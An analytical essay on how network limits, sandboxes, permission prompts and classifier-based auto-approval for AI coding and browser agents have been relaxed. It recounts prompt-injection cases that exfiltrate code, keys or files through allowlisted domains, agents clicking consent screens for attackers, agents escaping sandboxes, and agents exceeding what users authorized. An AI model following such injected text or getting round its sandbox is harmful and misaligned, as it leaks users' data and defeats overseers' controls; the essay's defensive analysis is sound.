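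The argument does much less to justify broad exceptions. The return requires the agent only to read one email and enter one number in one form. Agent Origin Sets would let the agent pass the whole inbox to the shop, and ceLLMate would let it put anything in the form. SOPGuard comes closest to allowing only what the return requires, because it stops at each transfer, but its pop-up identifies only the two sites.

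Developers could combine these methods, using ceLLMate's policies to limit the agent to the return form and SOPGuard's labels to identify text from the webmail. The user would then see a single question, whether to enter "48213" from their email in the shop's return form. Meng and colleagues left data tracking to future work. The combination would also need a sitemap for the shop, and users would have to read the question before answering it.

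## Internet access for coding agents

Browser agents work online, so the rules for them are meant to control where they carry data. A coding agent can work under a simpler and stricter rule, with no internet access, because much of its work involves only files it already has. OpenAI released its coding agent Codex under this rule on May 16, 2025. Eighteen days later, the company let users turn internet access on.

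### Codex without a network

This first version of Codex ran on OpenAI's servers. The user described a task, such as fixing a bug, and Codex worked on a copy of the project inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Each task had two phases:

1. During setup, the container was online. It ran a script that the user had prepared, which downloaded the project's dependencies, the outside software packages that the code needs.
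2. OpenAI's software then cut the connection and gave the model control. The model could edit files and run commands and tests, but OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) specifies that it could not reach any website or other outside service.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) gives several reasons for the second phase. Without a network, nobody could use Codex to attack other computers, and the model could not flood a server with requests, delete a remote database by mistake, or read a web page that contained injected instructions. The project's files or dependencies might still contain such instructions, but a model that followed them could not send the user's code to an attacker.

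OpenAI had also trained the model to ignore injected instructions, and it ignored them in 98% of tests. Some tests used simple instructions, such as printing the word "HACKED!", so a determined attacker might succeed more often. The closed network limited the damage when the model did follow an injected instruction.

The rule also blocked useful work. A setup script can install only what the user expects the task to need, so if Codex needed another package halfway through, it could not download it. It also could not run a test that contacts an outside service, such as a payment company's test server. Maginative's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* reports that developers had been asking for internet access since the launch. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for 'Legitimate Tasks'* reports that when OpenAI granted it, the uses it listed were installing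 and upgrading packages and running tests that need external resources.

### The switch of June 3, 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that internet access would be "off by default" and that it involved "complex tradeoffs". Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quoted the announcement and thought the approach sensible. Users turn access on separately for each environment, the saved configuration in which Codex works on a project. They then choose which domains the agent may reach:

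| Choice | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only domains that the user adds |
| Common dependencies | 71 preset domains, plus any that the user adds |
| All | Every domain |

Users can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally only fetch information. Codex then blocks POST and the other request types that programs use to upload or change data.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates the danger with a bug report that asks the reader to run a command. If the user tells Codex to fix the bug, Codex runs the command, which sends part of the project's latest change to an attacker's server. In the original closed container, the same command would have failed.

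About three weeks after the switch appeared, it briefly disappeared from the settings page, apparently because of a bug. In *Codex missing internet access controls*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user called Codex "almost useless" for new projects without it. Others had workflows that no longer ran, and one said internet access was the only reason to choose Codex over its competitors.

The thread is weak evidence about Codex users in general, because people who didn't miss the switch had no reason to post. But it shows how quickly some people came to depend on the exception. OpenAI would probably face similar complaints if it removed internet access on purpose. Google spent years contacting the remaining users of `document.domain` before turning it off.

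The exception is better designed than most of the web's early ones. The user has to ask for it, can limit it to a few domains and can withdraw it later. The code at risk usually belongs to the user or the user's employer, so the person who gains from the exception also bears much of the risk. In this respect it resembles CORS more than JSONP. How far the rule has eroded in practice depends on how many people chose "All", and OpenAI's documentation doesn't include that number.

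### Codex's defaults since then

The default for the public internet stayed the same for at least the first year. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still described the agent phase in the cloud as offline unless the user enabled access. Passwords and keys a user supplies for setup are deleted before the agent phase begins, so even an agent with internet access cannot leak them. The preset list had 71 domains in both June 2025 and May 2026, although OpenAI had said it would update the list in response to feedback.

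Codex can also run on the user's own computer, where the operating system stops Codex's commands from accessing the network or changing files outside the project. The user can approve a command that needs the network, or turn network access on in a settings file. Another setting, `danger-full-access`, removes the sandbox entirely. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, an OpenAI post from November, Bolin (2026) still describes the file and network limits as under the user's control.

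One local default did become looser in January 2026, when OpenAI turned on web search for Codex on users' computers. By default, the results come from copies of pages that OpenAI has stored, not from the live web. Text written by strangers can reach the model again, which the closed container had prevented. The commands the model runs remain offline unless the user allows network access, so an injection in a search result would still need another way to get data out.

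OpenAI released a new Codex Cloud in October 2026 that can also join a company's private network. Tailscale, whose software connects the machines in such networks, welcomed the feature but warned that Codex could by default reach nearly everything on the network, because many companies keep Tailscale's initial access rules, which let every machine contact every other. A company has to opt in by connecting Codex with a key, but the exception is very broad unless someone also writes rules for it. Tailscale's post does not cover whether the new version has public internet access by default, so the offline default is documented only up to May.

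A coding agent on a private network brings back a risk that early web scripts posed, because text from outside may influence a program already behind the firewall.

### GitHub's firewall and Claude Code's sandbox

GitHub's Copilot coding agent started with limited internet access instead of none, through a firewall that allows a list of hosts GitHub recommends. On July 16, 2025, GitHub gave each repository (where a project's code is stored) a settings page where its managers can add hosts, drop the recommended list for a stricter setup, or turn the firewall off. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the changes it proposes. The warning helps people fix a task that failed for lack of access, but may encourage them to add whatever host the agent tried to reach.

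Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer and was not isolated in this way at first. It could read files but asked before changing anything or running most commands. Anthropic added a sandbox in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to limit both files and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and an agent that could change any file could alter the system to get network access.

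The sandbox covers the commands Claude runs in a shell (the text interface for controlling a computer) and any programs those commands start. They can change files only in the project folder and a few other places. All their network traffic goes through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. The list starts out empty, and when a command tries to reach a new domain, Claude Code can ask the user whether to allow it.

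More than a year later, the sandbox is still off by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the documentation as of December 2026. Several parts of Claude Code also work outside it:

- Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. A domain missing from the sandbox's allowlist may still be open to the web tool.
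- Local MCP servers, add-on programs that connect an agent to other software and data, run with all of the user's access.
- So do hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points.

Users can also exempt particular commands. Docker, a common program for running containers, does not work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic's *Sandboxing* suggests adding it to a list of commands that run outside. If the sandbox blocks another command, Claude can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` option, which the user normally has to approve. In May 2026, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and then ran commands without it. Companies can turn off these fallbacks.

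Each exception has a plausible reason, and most resemble exceptions to the same-origin policy. Docker would stop working without its exception, just as logins broke when Chrome withheld cookies. But Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, unlike the same-origin policy, which browsers applied to every user.

| Agent | Network access by default | How it can be widened |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud (May 2026) | None while the agent works | A preset list, the user's own list, or all domains |
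| Codex on the user's computer (May 2026) | None for commands, but web search in stored pages | Approval of a command, a network setting, or full access |
| Copilot coding agent (July 2025) | GitHub's recommended hosts | More hosts, or no firewall |
| Claude Code with the sandbox on (December 2026) | No domains for shell commands | Allowed domains, or commands outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code as installed (December 2026) | No sandbox, only permission rules | Looser permission rules |

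### How data leaves through a permitted domain

An allowlist checks where a request is going, so it doesn't help if the permitted domain accepts data from anyone. Suppose a company lets its agent reach `github.com` to download packages. An attacker can open an account there. If injected text gets the agent to upload a private file to the attacker's project, the firewall lets the request through because the domain is approved. Anthropic's documentation warns against allowing such broad domains, with GitHub as its example.

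Allowlists in Content Security Policy failed for a similar reason. A trusted domain with a JSONP endpoint would return an attacker's code. With coding agents, the main danger is leaking data, since the trusted domain stores what the agent sends.

Codex's preset list contains many domains of this kind. GitHub, GitLab and SourceForge host anyone's projects, and anyone can publish a package on sites such as `npmjs.org` and `pypi.org`. Willison warned that any of the 71 domains might offer an unexpected way to leak data, so he also recommended limiting the request types. That limit blocks ordinary uploads, but a request that only fetches a page can still carry data in its URL. Trail of Bits leaked data from a browser agent through Google search terms, and `google.com` is on the preset list.

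A narrower permission can avoid much of this. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, it sends code to GitHub through a proxy that holds the user's login, so the agent never receives it. The proxy checks what the agent sends, for example that it changes only the version of the project the user chose, and then adds the login. The agent can deliver its work but cannot use the user's GitHub account for anything else. Like ceLLMate's policies for browser agents, this permits an action instead of a whole site. But someone has to write such a proxy for each service, whereas adding a domain to a list takes seconds.

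### Anthropic's containment designs and what went wrong

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described how the company isolates three products. Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat stays in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and cannot access the user's files. Claude Code relies on an optional sandbox and the user's approval, because most of its users are programmers who can judge a command. Most users of Claude Cowork, which does office work, can't judge commands, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which could access only the folders the user had chosen.

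The post is unusually open about failures. Willison (2026), in a comment also titled *How we contain Claude across products*, praised the post because companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

One failure in Cowork involved a permitted domain. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits everything that anyone can do at that domain.

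Anthropic kept the domain because Cowork would have stopped working without it. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the login issued for that session, so requests with the attacker's login are rejected. This narrowed the exception without removing anything users needed. Anthropic could do this because it controls both the agent and the server the agent contacts. A company that allows GitHub or a package site cannot easily add such a check.

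In another case, the instruction came from the user. During an internal security test in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste an ordinary-looking task into Claude Code. One step was to send the employee's cloud login keys to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training against prompt injection helped little, because the request appeared to be what the user wanted. According to Anthropic, only limits on the network and on readable files work in such cases.

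But Claude Code's users get those limits only if they turn on the sandbox that restricts the network. Even then, according to the December documentation, commands can read most of the computer, including the files that usually store such keys, unless the user blocks access. An empty allowlist would stop a sandboxed command from sending the keys out, but only the network rule would then protect them.

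Anthropic also loosened Cowork's design for practical reasons. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the software that controls the agent out of the virtual machine but kept running code inside it. It judged the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that this code can reach.

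Moving local MCP servers out of the virtual machine was a larger concession. Some of them need to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases, which they could not reach from inside the virtual machine. They now run like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators can decide which ones to allow. By July 2026, Anthropic had changed the arrangement again and ran Cowork sessions on its own servers by default.

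Isolation also created a problem for security teams, because the software companies use to detect attacks on employees' computers could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of what the agent did, but concedes that these are no substitute for live monitoring. A security team could reasonably ask for a weaker boundary in order to see more, adding to the pressure for exceptions from people who want convenience.

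Anthropic reports that widely used components, such as the virtual machine software, held up, and that the flaws were in parts the company had written itself. A sandbox can also fail without anyone adding an exception. Anthropic says its models have sometimes escaped one to finish a task. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September 2026 after its agents got out of a sandbox for a second time. Careful rules about exceptions would not prevent these failures of enforcement.

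### The rules OpenAI sets for its own staff

OpenAI's employees use Codex under tighter rules than its customers must follow. OpenAI (2026) explains that Codex may contact expected destinations, is blocked from others, and needs approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample configuration lists only two permitted entries, Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's domains, and blocks a site where anyone can post text. It requires web searches to use stored pages and leaves out the setting that removes the sandbox. Employees cannot override these requirements.

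The sample is probably not the full policy, but it shows that a company can work with a list much shorter than the 71 preset domains. Even this short list may raise the same problem that Anthropic had with its own servers, because it permits all of OpenAI's domains. The post does not discuss whether Codex checks which account a request uses.

OpenAI's rules have exceptions too. Common commands that only read information, such as one that lists proposed code changes on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. A second AI agent can approve other requests to leave the sandbox if it considers them low-risk, so that employees don't have to. OpenAI uses logs of blocked requests and prompts to find where the rules need adjusting. Like Chrome's usage counters, these logs can support narrowing an exception or widening it.

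### Fewer interruptions inside the sandbox

Web developers mostly experienced the same-origin policy as an obstacle, but a sandbox can save a coding agent's user some work. Without one, Claude Code has to ask permission for each command that might do harm. With one, the user can let commands run without approving each of them, because the operating system limits what they can damage. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

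Anthropic said when it announced the sandbox that the figure comes from use inside the company, so other users may see a different reduction. Anthropic's employees probably know the tool well and may already have had suitable domains on their allowlists. The figure also measures only interruptions, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or how many of the prompts it eliminated users would have refused.

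Still, it is good evidence that isolation and usefulness need not conflict. Anthropic also provides a ready-made container for running Claude Code unattended, reasoning that a tighter boundary lets people supervise less. Browser makers similarly restored `SharedArrayBuffer` only to isolated pages, but a Claude Code user can turn on the sandbox with one command, without anyone else's help.

The incentive favors isolation only for tasks that fit inside the boundary, such as editing a project and running its tests. When a task needs a new package or an outside service, the sandbox itself causes a prompt, and the quickest way to avoid the next one is to allow the domain permanently. A user whose agent needs many services would therefore have many reasons to add domains to the list of allowed ones.

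## Permission prompts and automatic approval

Users can avoid reviewing a coding agent's permission prompts by allowing a domain permanently, approving prompts without reading them, writing a rule that approves many commands in advance, or switching the prompts off. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked before it changed files or ran most shell commands. This default did not change during that time, but Anthropic's figures suggest that many users had stopped applying it.

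### What users did with the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of prompts that users approved at 93%. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which is also the source of the other figures here:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
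| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands (June) | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts bypassed | 25% |

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

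Claude Code can also propose a plan and wait for the user to accept it before making changes. Users rejected 39% of these plans, so they evidently read many of them. But people may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, not because it is dangerous. A plan is also written in ordinary language and covers a whole task, whereas permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day from a developer.

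The rules that users wrote are stronger evidence. An allow rule makes Claude Code run matching commands without asking. The first of these covers only a project's tests, and the second covers every command that begins with `python`:

```
Bash(npm test)
Bash(python:*)
```

The `python` command runs any Python program it is given, so the second rule lets the agent delete files or send them to a server through Python. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) summarizes the problem as "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences."

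Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule allowing Python or a similar program. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who had written a rule had permitted almost anything, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half had. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

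OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside its sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off. These users work for the company that makes Codex, so they probably knew the risks.

Users also loosen the rule as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

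*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effects clear, such as a request to run a setup script whose contents the prompt didn't show. Such reports cannot show how often agents cause harm, but they show that both habits have contributed to it.

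### Fatigue before and after agents

Browsers had trouble with permission prompts long before agents did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people often overlook or misunderstand permission requests, and that security warnings work poorly if they don't match how non-experts think about the danger. Repeated privacy notices also become a considerable burden, and fatigue may make each further request less effective. Attackers have exploited this to get people to grant browser permissions they didn't intend to.

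Something similar may happen when people review agents' finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents, made by 400 people who had each done at least ten, and reports rising approval and declining scrutiny. Some of the rise in approval could be justified if the agents improved or the reviewers learned which changes were safe.

Developers of agents therefore have to be careful about what they infer from a user's approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may approve repeatedly out of habit or pressure to keep working, so repeated approval does not by itself mean that they want the same decision made automatically next time. Users would probably develop the same fatigue with the confirmations in SOPGuard, the defense for browser agents.

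### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order of the checks, which in simplified form is:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, apart from the broadest allow rules.
2. It permits most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder.
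3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude is told why and looks for another way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the version that Anthropic described in March, the classifier first made a quick decision that leaned toward blocking. If it flagged an action, it checked the action again using the same information, this time reasoning before it answered. The second stage reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked by mistake from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through a larger share of dangerous actions.

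The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's arguments therefore cannot influence the classifier, and injected text cannot reach the classifier directly. Google kept web page content away from Chrome's gating function for the same reason. But the classifier also lacks some relevant facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier may not be able to tell whose job it is.

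While auto mode is on, Claude Code also ignores users' own rules that allow every shell command or every Python command, because these rules would let the commands most able to cause damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as the one for running tests, still apply. The broad rules stay in the settings file and take effect again if the user leaves auto mode.

Anthropic could suspend these rules without breaking people's work because the classifier also prevents most of the prompts that the rules were meant to avoid. Similarly, Google could turn off `document.domain` more easily because postMessage was available. But the broadest exception is bypassing the prompts altogether, and auto mode changes nothing for users who do that unless they switch to it.

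Auto mode can also narrow exceptions for network access. If the sandbox is on, Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. Approval opens those hosts for that command only, so the user has less reason to allow a domain permanently.

Limits that the user states in conversation are less durable. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block attempts to upload code. But it rereads the conversation for that message at every check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

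### From preview to default

Auto mode went from a preview to the default in less than five months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Preview for Team plans |
| July 10 | Available to all Claude Code users |
| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Rollout as the default in most Claude apps on those plans |
| By November 12 | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

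The first two dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the August change the day it happened. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms the situation in November and lists exceptions. Sessions still start in the old mode, now called Manual, if they run without a user present or belong to an organization with special settings for health data.

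Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. A project's settings file cannot turn on auto mode or bypass all permission prompts. But it can start sessions in a mode that lets Claude edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking, so somebody else's project can still remove some permission prompts.

### The test with 1,053 people

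Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never caused anything dangerous to run. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

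| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

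The testers weren't risking their own code or data, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. If sessions varied in length, the decline could also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who approve quickly would get there sooner. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment does not cover commands that are harmful only in certain situations. Anthropic commissioned the study and had a commercial interest in its result. But the gap is so large that better conditions would probably have narrowed it without reversing it.

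Yan's independent study found people much more attentive. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry, split into three groups, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They were also selective, with 88% approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approving a public post that the user was traveling.

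These prompts were few and described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal. A programmer who sees hundreds of technical commands, nearly all harmless, has a much harder task. Together, the two studies suggest that human approval can work for occasional, understandable questions but works badly as a check on every command.

In Yan's second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven actions that went too far, and users blocked these 53.9% of the time. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the classifier can block an action itself. Yan's third group wrote its own rules in advance and did worst, blocking the actions that went too far about 40% of the time. These users chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when asked.

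Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

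Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

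In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could stop a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package before the tests. The command would look like normal preparation, but the second package would steal the user's data.

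### When the user's permission is unclear

Classifiers are worse at judging whether the user has permitted an action than whether the action is dangerous. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and 52 cases are too few for a precise rate.

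*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code for this weakness. The 128 tasks included canceling jobs and deleting old files, and the requests often left the limits unstated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that only the user's own files should go. The agent tried to delete somebody else's, and the automatic checker approved the deletion.

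The researchers recorded every action that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorized. They then had the checkers judge the same actions again, with and without a sentence that stated the limits:

| Agent | Approved during the task | Approved when checked again | Approved once the limits were stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% |
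| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% |

For 132 of the 143 actions, the limit that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have taken it into account. Stronger models did not reliably do better. The high approval rates therefore don't mean that the checkers would let through most dangerous commands.

But the user would have known whose files they wanted to delete. A classifier that replaces the user lacks that knowledge, which matters only if the user would have read the prompt. Yang and colleagues did not test how often people would have caught these mistakes.

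Stating the limits at the start helped more than checking each step. When the researchers added these limits to the requests and reran all the tasks, no agent attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The researchers took the limits from the answer key, but users would have to think of every limit in advance. Codex's checker also sometimes recognized a limit but approved the action anyway, as it did for 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky.

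### A check given up, or a check replaced

There is a good case that Anthropic gave up a human check for convenience. It promotes auto mode for tasks that run for hours, and reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Careful users who had never changed their settings lost the prompts unless they noticed the announcement and switched back. Few people change a default, as Merriman of DoubleClick argued about cookies in 1997.

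In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments and wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Its August announcement left out the advice about isolation but still recommended human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

The counterargument is that the human check had mostly stopped working before Anthropic replaced it. A quarter of sessions started with no prompts, and many other users had rules that let the agent run almost any program. For these users, auto mode adds a check. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permissions entirely.

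OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is fair, because the Codex sandbox still sets the limits and the reviewer only considers requests to cross them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and only three actions led to a question for the user. The description fits Claude Code less well, because its sandbox is off by default and much more depends on the classifier.

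The evidence favors the second case for obviously dangerous commands, which most testers approved and the classifier usually blocked. The first case is stronger for users who did read the prompts, especially when only they knew the limits of the task. The overall effect depends on how many users switched to auto mode from bypassing prompts and how many switched from reviewing them carefully. Anthropic published its figures a week before the change, so they cannot include either number.

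Neither automatic reviewer offers the certainty of an enforced limit on files or network access. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer and do not expect such systems to give firm guarantees. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### Agents that answer consent screens

In auto mode, the user at least knows that a model is answering the prompts. A browser agent can also answer a question that a website meant for the account holder. When an outside app requests access to someone's account, the service normally shows a consent screen and treats a click on "Approve" as that person's decision. Attackers have long tried to trick people into clicking, and an agent in a logged-in browser can click in the person's place.

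In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. An attacker had added a two-sentence note to the page saying that the export was blocked until an access review was complete and recommending the "default positive option". The agent followed a link to a different origin and approved an outside app's access to the account. In the other, the agent registered the attacker's chosen address to receive the account's billing events.

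Without a defense, the agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs. When the page had a harmless note instead, they attempted it in none of 92 runs. Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize an approval, and it still approved the access in 7 of 10 runs.

A check at the service worked much better. Before the agent started, the test server received a list of what the user's task had authorized, and it rejected any approval that was not on the list. The agents still sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, but no request succeeded. The server accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

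The 100% success rate applies to two fairly direct notes on Hossen's own test server. In a separate test, a less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none with an earlier OpenAI model. Some real services also ask for the password again before granting access. The proposed check is harder to use outside a test, because the service must know that an agent is controlling the browser and have a trustworthy list of what the user authorized.

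In 49 of the 53 consent-screen runs in which the server blocked the approval, the agent's final report still recommended that the user approve the access. A user who followed that advice would give the attacker's app access with their own click, and the server would have no basis for rejecting it.

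## Whether agents will follow the web's path: the arguments

Some limits on agents have already loosened. OpenAI gave Codex internet access eighteen days after releasing it, and Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with auto mode. A few changes in under two years are too little evidence to predict where the limits will settle. Security researchers who expect trouble mainly cite how organizations treat risk and the protections that browsers have but agents lack.

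### Competition, friction and the normalization of deviance

Roesner blames competitive pressure for the early release of browser agents. Netscape and Microsoft's decision to keep third-party cookies enabled supports this concern. But competition doesn't always favor looser rules. Apple and Mozilla later restricted the same cookies in browsers that competed with Chrome, although both had less advertising income to lose than Google.

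Impatient users are a greater threat to agents' isolation rules than they were to the same-origin policy. Most web users have never noticed the policy. It frustrated developers, who had to persuade a browser maker to change it or find a way around it. Agent users run into the limits directly and can loosen them on their own, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organization can drift into danger without anyone deciding to take a large risk. She examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed on an unusually cold morning. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for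 this process, in which an organization departs from its own safety rules, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has demonstrated many prompt injections, applied the concept to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), an essay on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger worries that companies let a model's output trigger serious actions as if the output were reliable. Because this usually goes well, they relax or drop human review. In Rehberger's account, shortcuts meant to be temporary become standard practice, and people eventually forget why the safeguards existed. Rehberger thinks competition makes this worse, and notes that vendors promote agents while warning customers that the same agents might compromise their computers.

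In a post with the same title, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before an attack caused serious economic harm.

Past success is sometimes good evidence, however. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 similar tasks without a harmful mistake. If mistakes occur independently, its user can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such tasks is below 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would get through 1,000 tasks without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). For low-stakes tasks, it would be reasonable to review less.

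But this calculation assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. That assumption failed for Challenger, whose last launch was colder than those before it. An attacker can deliberately make the next task different. An agent's behavior in a thousand tasks on harmless pages is very weak evidence of what it will do on a page written to deceive it. Rehberger's argument is therefore much stronger for prompt injection than for ordinary mistakes.

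The web's record fits the concept only in part. Security specialists already knew that JSONP callbacks were risky, but large companies put off a fix until Spagnuolo published a working attack. Third-party cookies and `document.domain`, by contrast, lasted because sites depended on them, even though browser makers understood the harm. A convincing demonstration can overcome complacency, but sites that depend on a feature usually need a replacement, such as `postMessage` for `document.domain`.

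### A few vendors and little old software

There are also reasons to expect agents to do better than the web. A few companies make the leading agents and can change their defaults within weeks, and they don't have to keep decades of old pages working.

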